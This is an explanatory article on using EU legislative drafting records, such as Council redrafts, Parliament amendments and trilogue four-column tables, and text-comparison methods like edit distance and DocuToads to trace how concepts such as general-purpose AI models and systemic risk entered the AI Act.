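# Using legislative drafting records to trace how AI risk concepts entered law

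## How an EU law is drafted and which documents survive

The drafting record of a law consists of the documents that officials and politicians produce while writing it: proposals, redrafts, amendments, committee opinions, negotiating tables and cover notes. A researcher can read these in order to look for the earliest surviving document that contains a given term (its first attested appearance), find out which institution proposed it, and follow changes in the wording up to adoption. The true first use may well be older, since people also draft by telephone and in files that nobody keeps.

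The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, suits this kind of reading because its text changed so much before it became law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the level of risk they pose. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). These models are the trained components that chatbots and many other products run on. The Act associates them with systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to their high-impact capabilities. Loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is less prominent. To work out when any of these ideas entered the text, a reader has to know who writes which documents in Brussels, and in what order.

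### Recitals and articles

An EU regulation opens with citations, which begin "Having regard to" and name the treaty articles and opinions behind it. Numbered recitals then give the reasons for the law, followed by the articles, which contain the rules, and any annexes. Whether a concept appears in an article or a recital matters a good deal, because an article can impose a duty or a ban, while a recital guides the interpretation of the articles but creates no obligation by itself.

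Recitals usually use "should", and articles use "shall". Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in a volunteer-run database of Parliament's work, lists an amendment signed in June 2022 by Tudorache, one of the two members in charge of the AI Act. It proposed a new Recital 17a on police systems that predict whether a person will offend, ending with "Such AI systems should therefore be prohibited." That sentence could not have banned the systems without a matching line in Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The verb is only a rough guide to legal force, though. In amendment 374, Tudorache put the words "shall not include" into Recital 8, where they would have had no more force than the words of any other recital.

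### From proposal to published law

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council and the Parliament must agree on the same text. The Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure* that a proposal can go through up to three rounds of examination, or readings, but more than 85% of laws pass at the end of the first or the beginning of the second. Each law has a procedure number that stays the same throughout. The AI Act's number is 2021/0106(COD), which is the most useful search term in any of the databases.

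The Commission has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. Its staff consult interested parties and normally write an impact assessment, and the College of Commissioners then jointly adopts the text (*Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, European Parliament, 2020). The handbook has a newer edition, but the rule numbers in the 2020 edition match those on the AI Act papers. The AI Act proposal, COM(2021) 206, is on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, along with two staff working documents. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2021/0106/COD COM (2021) 206* lists Commissioner Thierry Breton as the leading person and the Commission's digital department as the leading service, but it does not name the officials who wrote the articles. EUR-Lex also gives each document a CELEX number, which is 52021PC0206 for the proposal and 32024R1689 for the finished law. The initial 5 stands for preparatory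 documents and the 3 for legislation.

The Commission also sends its proposal to national parliaments and advisory bodies. The European Economic and Social Committee gave an opinion on the AI Act in September 2021, and the European Committee of the Regions and the European Central Bank followed in December. These opinions are older than any of the Parliament's committee opinions on the Act, but they are easy to overlook when searching for a concept's first appearance.

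**The Council's redrafts.** National experts review the proposal in a working party, in this case the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The government holding the Council's rotating presidency chairs the Council's work on the proposal. It circulates redrafts, known as Presidency compromise texts, and seeks support from as many delegations as it can. The cover lists the Presidency as the sender, so a reader usually cannot tell from the text alone which government asked for a change.

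Disputes that the experts cannot settle go up to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to ministers, the only ones who vote formally. The Council may then adopt a general approach, its agreed negotiating position. According to the European Parliament, this increasingly serves as the Council's mandate for negotiations. The Council's formal first-reading position comes later, after the Parliament has adopted its own. General approaches, once public, are in the Council's document register. The register is also the place to look for compromise texts, because EUR-Lex gives only a sparse list of dates for Council work. For the AI Act, it lists eight dates of discussion up to the general approach, and none between 22 April and 6 December 2022.

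**The Parliament's amendments.** The Parliament works on the same proposal at the same time. Its President refers the text to a lead committee, which appoints a rapporteur to steer it. The AI Act had two joint lead committees: Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

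The rapporteur's draft report contains the first amendments from inside the Parliament. Other members then table their own by a deadline, and at least one member of the lead committee must sign each one. Parltrack lists 361 amendments to the AI Act under Tudorache's name alone. Each entry includes the amendment's number, its place in the proposal, its wording, the date and the committee. Amendment 311, dated 13 June 2022, only adds a mention of the European Central Bank's opinion to the citations. Before the committee votes, the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs, who speak for the other political groups, often meet informally to write compromise amendments that merge or replace the earlier ones. Wording from one member's amendment can therefore end up in a text shared by several groups.

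Other committees contribute through opinions, which are sets of amendments addressed to the lead committee. The cover of an opinion lists the rapporteur of the committee that issued it. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) is dated 14 June 2022, lists Eva Maydell as rapporteur and marks the committee as "associated" under Rule 57. Associated committees share responsibility for part of the subject and, unlike ordinary opinion committees, can take some of their amendments to the full Parliament if the lead committee rejects them. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), for which Axel Voss was rapporteur, followed on 12 September and is 74 pages long. A term in an opinion is a proposal to the lead committee, and many such proposals go no further.

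The lead committees' report then goes to plenary, the full Parliament. Plenary adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023. EUR-Lex lists that vote as a decision on amendments and dates the Parliament's first-reading position to March 2024. So the June 2023 text, which people often cite as "the Parliament's version", was a negotiating mandate.

The Parliament puts draft reports, final reports, opinions, amendments and adopted texts in its Legislative Observatory, which has an online file for each procedure. The European Parliament's *Ongoing legislative procedures* lists fewer documents for the negotiations that follow. It includes the decision to open talks, the make-up of the negotiating team, and the provisional agreement with the committee's vote on it, but not the working tables in between.

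In a **trilogue**, representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate in private to agree one text. The Presidency leads for the Council, and the Commission acts as facilitator. Some meetings are between ministers or ambassadors and members of the Parliament, while others are technical sessions among experts. The negotiators work from the four-column document, which sets the three institutions' texts beside the draft agreement. ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, traces the format to the code of conduct for legislative negotiations, which refers to a joint document as their basis. A speaker's slides for the Public Affairs Council (2026) call the table "supreme" because negotiations revolve around it. The main case on public access to these tables is the General Court's *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018).

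EUR-Lex has no entry for the AI Act between 14 June 2023 and 13 March 2024, a period that includes all of the political trilogues. Someone who relied on EUR-Lex alone would see that the law differs from Parliament's mandate, but not how the text changed during the negotiations.

**Adoption.** A trilogue deal is informal, and the Parliament and the Council must each still approve it. In March 2024 the Parliament adopted the agreed text of the AI Act as its first-reading position by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The presidents of the two institutions signed the Act, and the Official Journal of the EU published it. The text is on EUR-Lex.

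### The AI Act's timeline

The dates of the first four political trilogues below come from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Presidency note written two weeks before the final deal. The date of the deal comes from the Council's *Timeline*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council unanimously adopts its general approach |
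| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position; the first political trilogue follows at once |
| 18 July 2023 | Second trilogue: agreement on some less controversial parts and on most of the innovation chapter |
| 2–3 October 2023 | Third trilogue, in Strasbourg: no agreement on high-risk classification or on scope |
| 24 October 2023 | Fourth trilogue, in Brussels: agreement on how to classify high-risk systems, none on foundation models |
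| 6–9 December 2023 | Fifth trilogue, ending in a provisional agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament adopts the agreed text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 13 June 2024 | The presidents of the two institutions sign |
| 12 July 2024 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force |
| July 2026 | An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, enters into force |

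The amending law was signed on 8 July, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Official pages differ on some of the earlier dates. EUR-Lex dates the Commission's adoption of the proposal to 22 April 2021, a day later than the Council does. The European Parliament dates a trilogue to September 2023, while the Presidency's note dates it to 2 and 3 October. The Parliament also places its own final vote in March 2023 in one sentence and in March 2024 in another. A one-day discrepancy seldom matters when dating a concept, but a one-year discrepancy does, so documents written at the time are safer to rely on than later summaries.

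### How to read the four-column document

The Presidency's note of 24 November 2023 has the four-column document as its annex. Its cover gives the note's number, 15688/23, and the numbers of two earlier documents: 13921/23, the previous Council document, and 8115/21, the Commission's proposal in the Council's own numbering. The note is addressed to the Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper). The word LIMITE, next to the note's number, is the Council's marking for documents that it does not automatically release to the public. Documents with this marking may still become public later, and this one is now on the Council's own document server.

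In the nine pages before the table, the Presidency told the ambassadors what it wanted to concede and asked them six questions. These pages are worth reading first because the table gives only the wording, without reasons. For example, the Parliament wanted deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but the Council's position contained no such duty. The Presidency wrote that some form of it was "absolutely necessary" for an overall deal, and proposed a light version limited to public bodies and private providers of services of general interest.

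The table covers most of Articles 1 to 55a. The Presidency put the remaining articles, together with the compromise proposals on foundation models and general-purpose AI, into a separate note, 15695/23. In spite of its name the table has five columns of text. Row 112, on the users to whom the Act applies, is a simple one:

| Part of the row | Content of row 112, Article 2(1)(b) |
|---|---|
| Colour code | G, for green |
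| Commission Proposal | "users" located in the Union |
| EP Mandate | "deployers" established or located in the Union |
| Council Mandate | "users" physically present or established in the Union |
| Draft Agreement | the Parliament's wording, with the label "Text Origin: EP Mandate" |
| Presidency | empty |

This row shows that the Commission wrote "user" here, that the Council kept it, and that by late November the negotiators had settled on the Parliament's term, "deployer". Bold italics mark additions to the Commission's text and strikethrough marks deletions. Copying the table as plain text removes this formatting and produces non-words such as "usersdeployers", which will disrupt keyword searches.

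Rows marked green were ready for the ambassadors to confirm, while red rows depended on political decisions at the fifth trilogue. The Presidency also mentioned yellow, for provisions still awaiting final checks. A green row with nothing under "Draft Agreement" often means that negotiators had dropped the provision. That is the natural reading of row 128g, where the Parliament had defined "large training runs". But row 126 is also green with an empty "Draft Agreement" cell, and it contains only the heading "Definitions", which nobody wanted to delete, so an empty cell needs checking against the final law.

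The **Text Origin** label seems to record which version the editors of the table last worked from. It is a clue to who wrote the words, but one still has to compare the columns. In row 112, the label matches the institution that wrote the text. In row 134, the definition of "distributor", all three institutions use the Commission's original wording, yet the label is "Council Mandate". Row 135 has the same label, although the agreed text includes "deployer", the Parliament's word. In row 125h, on open-source components, the draft agreement repeats the Parliament's text with square brackets added, but the label is "Presidency".

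The fifth column holds compromise proposals that the Presidency wanted to take into the last trilogue. In row 123, on military uses and national security, the draft agreement is empty and the fifth column has a new text in two parts. The Presidency explained in its note that it had borrowed "very limited elements" from the Data Act, another recent EU law, for the part on national security because the Parliament would not accept the general approach's wording. Few rows state the source of their wording so plainly. Text in this column had not yet been agreed, and in row 125h the Presidency left two alternative phrases in brackets, "widely available" and "under free and open-source licences", for others to choose between.

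**Row numbers.** A plain number, such as 112, marks a provision in the Commission's proposal. A letter after the number, at least in the opening articles, means that the Parliament or the Council added the provision later. Lettered rows are therefore the quickest place to look for new concepts, but the table aligns the texts by numbering rather than subject, so definitions of the same term can be in different rows. The Council's definition of "general purpose AI system" is in row 128c, because the Council had numbered it point 1b. The Parliament's definition of the same term, its point 1d, is in row 128f, just after its definition of "foundation model" in row 128e. A reader who stopped at row 128c would see an empty cell under "EP Mandate" and wrongly conclude that the Parliament had not defined the term.

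## What it means for a concept to enter law, and how drafts are compared

The four-column document of November 2023 contained two competing definitions of "general purpose AI system", neither of which was law. The date on which general-purpose AI entered EU law depends on what counts as entering. At least five events could count, and each leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Event | What to look for | Example from the AI Act |
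|---|---|---|
| A word appears in a draft | The word anywhere in a dated drafting document, even in a recital | "unintended issues of control", in a draft recital of December 2023 |
| The word gets a definition | An entry in the article on definitions | "foundation model", in the Parliament's mandate of June 2023 |
| An obligation attaches to it | An article in which the word settles who must do what | Article 28b of the same mandate, with requirements for foundation models |
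| It survives to the adopted text | The version in the Official Journal | "general-purpose AI model" |
| An authority applies it | A decision in a particular case that relies on the word | Any Commission decision that designates a model as one with systemic risk |

A concept can stop at any of these points. "Foundation model" had a definition and an article of requirements, but the adopted Act does not use it as a legal category. "Large training runs" seems to have got no further than a definition. The December draft does not define the phrase about control or attach a duty to it by name.

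The order can also vary, with a term appearing in a draft before its definition. On 28 November 2023, the Presidency of the Council of the EU sent the ambassadors note 16097/23, which covered the proposals on foundation models that had been left out of note 15695/23. Its list of definitions includes "downstream provider of an AI system", but with a placeholder instead of a definition. The definition had been added by 6 December, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which is on the website of Open Future, a European think tank.

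An authority applies a concept when it relies on that concept to decide a case. This happens after drafting, so drafting records cannot document it. The November draft would let the Commission designate a general-purpose AI model as presenting systemic risk, and such a designation would count as application. Guidelines would not count under this definition, although they may show how the authority intends to read the term.

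These distinctions matter most for dates. "The EU regulated general-purpose AI in 2023" is wrong if it means that anyone had a legal duty that year, because the definitions and duties were all still in drafts.

### The same word and the same idea

A concept is what people use a term to refer to. Drafters can change the term without changing the concept, or keep the term and change the concept, so tracing a concept takes two tests.

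A researcher can check whether a term has kept its meaning by comparing its definitions and looking for a case that only one of them covers. The November and December drafts both define "systemic risk at Union level" as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The November definition also mentions serious harm to "products, capital and services", among other things. The December definition leaves these out, adds fundamental rights, and requires that the harm can spread at scale across the value chain. A serious harm that could not spread this way might meet the November definition but would fail the December one. A search for "systemic risk" finds both drafts but doesn't show that the definition changed.

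The other test is to look for the same idea under different words. The Council had written an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems, and the Parliament an Article 28b on foundation models. The two articles share no key term, but the Presidency of the Council of the EU told the ambassadors that both approaches "seem to be motivated by the same concerns and objectives", and proposed to merge them under a third name, "general-purpose AI model". Someone who searched only for that name would miss the Parliament's contribution.

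A statement like this is about the best evidence we can expect that an idea has changed its name, but it does not show that the two terms mean the same thing. In the same paragraph, the Presidency wrote that the approaches focus on different parts of the value chain, since the Parliament's rules applied to models before anyone built them into a system. The Presidency also had a reason to stress what the texts had in common, because it was asking the ambassadors to accept a merger.

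Old vocabulary sometimes survives by accident. In the December text, a recital on copyright refers to general-purpose AI models but then mentions the training of "these foundation models". Most likely, someone wrote the passage for an earlier version and missed one phrase when updating it.

### What "first" means

The date of a first attested appearance depends on which documents a researcher can search. For example, the December text describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", a phrase that is not in the November note. But according to a line at the top of the December text, bold type marks changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2". So there was at least one other version, and the phrase may have been in it. From the November and December documents alone, a researcher can say only that the phrase had appeared by 6 December.

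A collection's starting date can mislead in the same way. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015) traced passages of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010, back to earlier bills. Their collection begins with the Congress that opened on 6 January 2009, and four bills introduced that day contain matching passages. When the earliest match falls on the first day of the collection, the idea is probably older than the collection. They note that the law's requirement that individuals buy health insurance had appeared in Republican bills in 1993.

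A researcher who claims to have found a concept's first attested appearance needs a search that other people could repeat. The researcher should list the documents searched, their dates, and the known gaps, such as Council papers that are still restricted. The search has to cover every spelling, because the November note alone uses "general-purpose AI model", "general purpose AI models" and "GPAI models". A keyword search runs on the text as the computer stores it, so the researcher also has to check scanned pages and words that strikethrough has merged. The researcher also has to read the definitions and recitals of the earlier versions, since a keyword search will miss an idea that appears under another name.

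The claim can then be modest and exact, such as "first attested in note 16097/23, among the public Council and Parliament documents under procedure 2021/0106(COD)". A single earlier appearance in those documents would refute it. Drafting records cannot show that the concept was invented in November 2023.

### Counting the edits between two drafts

Researchers can compare two versions of a definition by reading them side by side, but this is impractical for a hundred articles, so political scientists have borrowed methods from spell-checking and genetics. The simplest is edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one text into another. For laws, each change usually inserts, deletes or substitutes one word.

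On 28 November 2023 a general-purpose AI model was one "that is capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". Here is that clause aligned with its successor of 6 December:

| 28 November | 6 December | Change |
|---|---|---|
| that | that | none |
| | displays | insertion |
| | significant | insertion |
| | generality | insertion |
| | and | insertion |
| is capable to competently perform a wide range of | the same nine words | none |
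| distinctive | distinct | substitution |
| tasks | tasks | none |

Four insertions and one substitution make a distance of five.

A computer finds this alignment by filling in a grid, in a method named after Vladimir Levenshtein, who published the measure in 1966. Let D(i, j) be the cost of turning the first i words of the old text into the first j words of the new one. D(0, 0) is zero, and every other cell is the smallest of the available options:

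- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a word of the old text
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a word of the new text
- D(i−1, j−1) + 0 if the two words match, or plus the cost of a substitution if they differ

The last cell gives the distance. The program then works back from that cell through the steps that produced the minimum distance, and lists the edits. This list is called the backtrace. It is not always unique, because several routes can give the same minimum.

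How much a substitution counts is a convention. If it counts as one edit, the clause has a distance of five. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) uses a version of the formula that counts it as two, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, which would make the distance six. The result also depends on where the passage begins and ends. The full definition gains another "that" and loses a 14-word sentence that excluded research, development and prototyping before release, which brings the distance to 20 if every edit counts as one. Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same weights and the same units of text.

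Levenshtein's method doesn't recognise when text has been moved. If a drafter moves 100 words from one article to another, the method counts 100 deletions and 100 insertions. Drafters often move provisions, so Hermansson and Cross wrote DocuToads ("DOCUment Transpose Or Add, Delete, Substitute"), an algorithm that can recognise moves.

DocuToads also starts with a grid, with the old text along the top and the new text down the side. A cell gets a zero if its row and column words differ. If they match, it gets one more than the value of the cell diagonally above and to the left, so runs of matching words form diagonals of rising numbers. In the clause above, "that" gets a 1. The rows for "displays", "significant", "generality" and "and" contain only zeros, which indicates an addition. The nine words from "is" to "of" then form a diagonal from 1 to 9. "Distinct" has a row of zeros and "distinctive"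 a column of zeros, which together indicate a substitution, and "tasks" starts again at 1. A deletion would leave a column of zeros on its own. A moved passage keeps its rising diagonal, but off to one side.

The program then works from the bottom right-hand corner back to the top, taking the step with the lowest penalty each time. The penalty is 0 for following a run of matching words, 1 for a substitution or a move, 2 for an addition or a deletion, and 3 for any other step. The penalty of 3 stops the program from choosing a short match that would break up a longer one. Each word can match only one word in the other text. Hermansson and Cross also set a minimum length of about five words for a move, because common words such as "the" would otherwise produce false moves.

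The output of the comparison is a list of edits that the researcher can count by type or sort by article. The list shows the most efficient way to turn one text into the other, which may not be what the drafter did. If the drafter deleted a sentence and wrote a new one on another subject, the list will show a series of substitutions.

Hermansson and Cross tested DocuToads and Levenshtein distance on 20 EU laws that had gone to conciliation, the procedure used when the Parliament and the Council still disagree after two readings. Two other political scientists, Franchino and Mariotto, had already compared the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the joint text of each law by hand and recorded 525 substantive amendments. Across the 60 pairs of texts, three per law, DocuToads' counts accounted for 84% of the variation in the hand counts (an R-squared of 0.84), compared with 73% for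 Levenshtein's. Across 2,328 separate articles, the figures were 76% and 70%.

The two methods gave substantially different results for only four pairs, all of which had large moved passages. In the law on the Socrates education programme, for example, a list had moved from Article 2 to Article 3. Levenshtein's method counted 1,768 edits between the Council's and the Parliament's versions, while DocuToads counted 396.

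Some of this agreement with the hand counts is unsurprising, since a long and contested law will have many amendments by any measure. Hermansson and Cross also reread the 100 articles where DocuToads and the human coders differed most. In 39 of them, the program and the coders found the same change but assigned it to neighbouring articles. In 31, the coders counted a small change of wording as an amendment. In 15, the coders missed a real change that the program caught. Anyone who wants to know which article a new concept entered should therefore check the program's result by eye.

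In a second test, on 66 German bills, DocuToads' agreement with an earlier hand count of amended articles depended on what Hermansson and Cross counted. The match was good, with an R-squared of 0.87, when they ignored articles with 25 edits or fewer, a cut-off they chose because it gave the best fit. The total number of edits in a bill predicted the number of amended articles poorly, with an R-squared of 0.26. Comparing a pair of documents averaging 26,000 words took about half a minute on a desktop computer.

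### Finding passages that come from somewhere else

Edit distance is meant for comparing a text with its revision. But someone may introduce a concept by copying a paragraph from another bill, a committee opinion or an international declaration. The two documents will then have little else in common, so the edit distance between them will be useless for detecting the copying. Local alignment looks for the matching passage and ignores the rest.

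Wilkerson and colleagues used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences. It too fills in a grid, but character by character, and it awards points for similarity. A matching character adds 2 and a mismatch subtracts 1. A gap, where one text has words that the other lacks, subtracts 5, plus 0.5 for each character in the gap. The score never falls below zero, so unrelated text before a shared passage doesn't lower that passage's score. The program finds the highest score in the grid and traces back from it to the nearest zero. The match is the passage between those two points.

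The difficulty is the number of comparisons. The collection held 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills, which Wilkerson and colleagues split into 119,704 distinct sections. Comparing every section with every other would have meant checking 7.2 billion pairs. They kept only pairs that shared at least five ten-word sequences, ignoring sequences so common that they were probably standard legal phrasing. This left about 1.6 million pairs.

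US bills can share wording without sharing a policy idea, because they are full of stock provisions on reports, commissions and funding. The researchers defined a policy idea as a grant of legal authority, meaning a rule on what governments, private bodies or citizens can or cannot do. They read 3,400 matches and judged that about 16% contained a shared policy idea. They then trained a classifier to remove the stock provisions and kept only the remaining matches that scored at least 1,046. In testing, this procedure found 97.3% of the shared ideas, but 35% of the matches it flagged were false. That false match rate is reasonable for someone who plans to read the results, since a false match takes a minute to reject and a missed one may never be found. Wilkerson and colleagues later added more examples of stock phrasing to reduce the errors.

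They found that 312 of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of these bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. One section, on breaks for nursing mothers at work, matched part of a Senate bill that never left committee. The shared wording made up less than 60% of either section, so comparing whole sections might have missed the match.

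The researchers state that text reuse cannot establish causality, because two bills may draw on a common source or the borrowing may have gone the other way. For the nursing provision, they had better evidence than the wording. A congresswoman who had sponsored an identical bill in the House wrote on her website that she had worked with the senator to get it into the Act.

The score threshold also does not work for short texts. Each matching character earns two points, so a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters. The December definition of a general-purpose AI model has fewer than 400, so even two identical copies of it would fall below the threshold. Tracing definitions or single phrases in EU drafts requires a new set of hand-checked examples and a lower threshold, which will produce more false matches. *Text as Policy*, a later study of bills in US state legislatures,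 similarly checked its text-reuse algorithm against three independent tests.

### Language models and embeddings

Word matching fails when an amendment shares no text with the provision it changes, for example when it consists only of an instruction to delete an article. *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, a 2025 conference paper, gives this as a reason to use language models instead. It covers about 93,000 amendments from the Spanish parliament between 1996 and 2019, with more than 5,000 coded by hand as a check. For the EU, *Legislative decision-making and changes in policy design in the European Union*, also from 2025, adapts existing models to compare Commission proposals with the adopted laws. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) used language models to summarise amendments before matching them to the positions of lobby groups.

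The largest recent comparison of drafts covers US federal agencies, which publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split proposed and final rules into separate provisions. It found likely pairs using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together, and then used a language model to judge those pairs. In the 6,954 rulemakings with both documents available, 80,246 proposed provisions appeared unchanged in the final rule, 12,466 appeared with modifications and 70,279 did not appear. A model also sorted the modifications into 14 types, such as a tighter threshold, a new exception, a longer deadline or a cosmetic change.

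These types are much closer to what a lawyer would want to know than a count of edited words, but they have had little checking so far. One annotator reviewed ten pairings and ten modification labels and agreed with all of them, but could see the model's answers. In an internal audit, Spangher and colleagues had a model review the pairings a second time, and they changed the label on roughly 20% of the pairs as a result. They also extracted only provisions that require, permit, forbid or set conditions, and left out the agencies' reasons. Doing the same for an EU law would drop most of the recitals, where some AI risk concepts first appear.

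*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared two ways of finding ambiguous wording in 20 Greek laws. A language model flagged 312 instances, and a list of fixed patterns flagged 214. Most of the extra instances were circular references and contradictory clauses, which patterns cannot easily catch. The higher count does not by itself show that the model is more accurate. Experts have not yet checked the results, so some of the 98 extra instances may be mistakes.

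Embeddings can miss differences in wording that matter in legal drafts. *Project Alexandria* (2025) measured the similarity between scientific abstracts and altered versions of them, and found that a text with its words in random order often still scored as very similar to the original. The scores also could not show whether the facts and numbers in two texts agreed. Embeddings are useful for finding an old idea under a new name, but researchers then have to compare the wording directly.

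### Why distance does not measure legal importance

Hermansson and Cross assume that larger amendments tend to matter more, reasoning that legislators argue over every word. They note exceptions, since a negation or an altered number can change a provision's meaning with a single edit. Between the November and December drafts of the AI Act, for example, one substitution lowered the threshold for training compute tenfold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

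A text can also go through many edits without changing in legal effect. Hermansson and Cross explain their output with an example in which the European Community "can make a contribution" in one version and "is in a position to make a major contribution" in the next. The change takes six edits (one substitution and five additions), one more than the clause on general-purpose AI models, but it is hard to think of a court case whose outcome would depend on it.

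The five edits to that clause differ in importance. The four inserted words add a condition, since a model must now display significant generality as well as perform many tasks. An accompanying recital proposed in the draft suggests that models with at least a billion parameters could qualify. The change from "distinctive" to "distinct" looks like a correction of the English, and the draft's recitals still use "distinctive". The deletion of the sentence on research and prototyping may matter more than any of these, but one would have to check the rest of the draft and the adopted Act before concluding that the exclusion was permanently removed.

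Moves can be just as misleading, because a provision's effect can change while its wording stays the same. In the November draft, every provider of a general-purpose AI model had to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". The December draft moved this 16-word duty, unaltered, to the article for models with systemic risk, which released most providers from it. Levenshtein's method would count 32 edits, while DocuToads is designed to count such a transfer as a single move, on the view that reordering seldom changes policy.

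Some differences between versions don't change the law. *VersionRAG* (2025) compared 259 pairs of consecutive versions of UK statutes from the government's legislation website and found that 12 differed only in editorial markers giving dates of validity. It helps to remove such markers, page headers and footnotes before counting anything.

In *NitiBench+*, a study of Thai law, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) measured how the size of a legal change relates to its effect. They gave 13 language models questions from real court cases, along with either the law in force at the time or the current, amended text, and graded the answers out of ten. In the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the rule that decided the case, using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 on average. In the other 331, where only the wording had changed, using the current text made no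 difference to the score, however large the edit was.

The size of a change correlated only weakly with the loss of points, at about 0.35, though among the changes of rule, larger ones led to larger losses. But Akarajaradwong and colleagues also give an example of a very small change that altered a rule. A section of the Thai Bankruptcy Act had protected certain buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". The amendment replaced this phrase with "Section 115", so buyers whose transfers fell under Section 114 lost their protection.

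This is a problem for studies that use distance to decide who won a negotiation. A study of 111 EU laws, summarised by LSE (2022), compared each institution's negotiating position with the final law and took fewer edits to mean greater success. The errors may partly cancel out over many laws, but not necessarily in a single case. A government that gave up a page of recitals in return for one number would appear to have lost by this measure.

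## General-purpose AI and foundation models, from exclusion to a regulated category

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 does not contain the term "general purpose AI system". Nearly everything in it depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A system intended for selecting job applicants is high-risk and has to meet a long list of requirements, while similar software intended for sorting holiday photos would face almost none.

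This works badly for software that its developer sells for no particular use. Suppose a company offers a language model, and a customer uses it to build a tool for screening job applicants. Under the proposal, the customer is the provider of a high-risk system and has to document how the system works, although only the supplier knows how the model was trained. The Commission had noticed this problem and wrote in Recital 60 that third parties in the supply chain should cooperate with the provider, but it left the terms to their contracts. The later drafts differ mainly in how they divide the duties between these two companies.

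### Slovenia's Article 52a, November 2021

The Slovenian Presidency sent delegations the first partial redraft of the Act on 29 November 2021 (Council of the EU note 14278/21). The redraft adds Article 52a and Recital 70a on "general purpose AI systems", the first known use of the term in a draft of the Act.

The definition is only in the recital. It covers systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", with image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation as examples. Article 52a then sets out the legal effect in four paragraphs:

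- Marketing or using a general purpose AI system does not by itself bring the system under the Act.
- Anyone who markets such a system under their own name, or uses it, for a purpose that the Act regulates becomes the provider.
- The same goes for anyone who builds it into a regulated system, with or without modifying it.
- Open-source systems get the same treatment as others.

In the hiring example, the customer would have all the duties, except that a line in the recital calls for the supplier to cooperate "as appropriate".

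The Presidency's reason, also given in the recital, was that these systems should not count as having an intended purpose. This follows the logic of the Commission's proposal but leaves a gap, because the Commission defined an intended purpose as any use the provider intends, and a provider can intend a system for general use. The Slovenian drafters seem to have read "intended" as "specific".

The cover note also describes a broader exemption than the article does. The Presidency told delegations that putting a general purpose AI system on the market should not trigger "any of the requirements" of the Act. Article 52a provides only that marketing and use do not bring a system under the Act "by themselves only". The difference could matter for a general-purpose chatbot, because Article 52 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The provider would have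 no such duty according to the cover note, but a lawyer could argue either way under the article.

We don't know who first suggested the term. The Presidency had asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 governments had replied before it wrote the redraft. Any of them could have used the term earlier. The cover gives the Commission proposal's number as 8115/20, but the correct number for anyone searching for related papers is 8115/21.

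### France's Articles 4a to 4c, May 2022

The French Presidency reversed the exclusion less than six months later. The new text is in the English annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (note 9029/22, 13 May 2022), which has a French cover note. The Presidency said it wanted a better balance of duties between providers of general purpose AI systems and providers of high-risk systems who may use them.

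Article 3(1b) now defined the term, using the same examples as the Slovenian recital but a different test. A general purpose AI system was now one that "is intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", so the provider's intention counted as well as the system's abilities. The definition added that such a system may be used in "a plurality of contexts" and built into many other systems.

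Article 4b covered any general purpose AI system that could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. Such systems had to meet the requirements on risk management, training data, technical documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as most of the requirements on instructions for users. Article 4b left out the requirements in Article 12, on automatic logs, and Article 14, on human oversight. The Presidency gave no reason for the omissions, but both requirements depend heavily on the setting in which the system is used. Providers would check their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years, and give companies building on their systems the information those companies needed.

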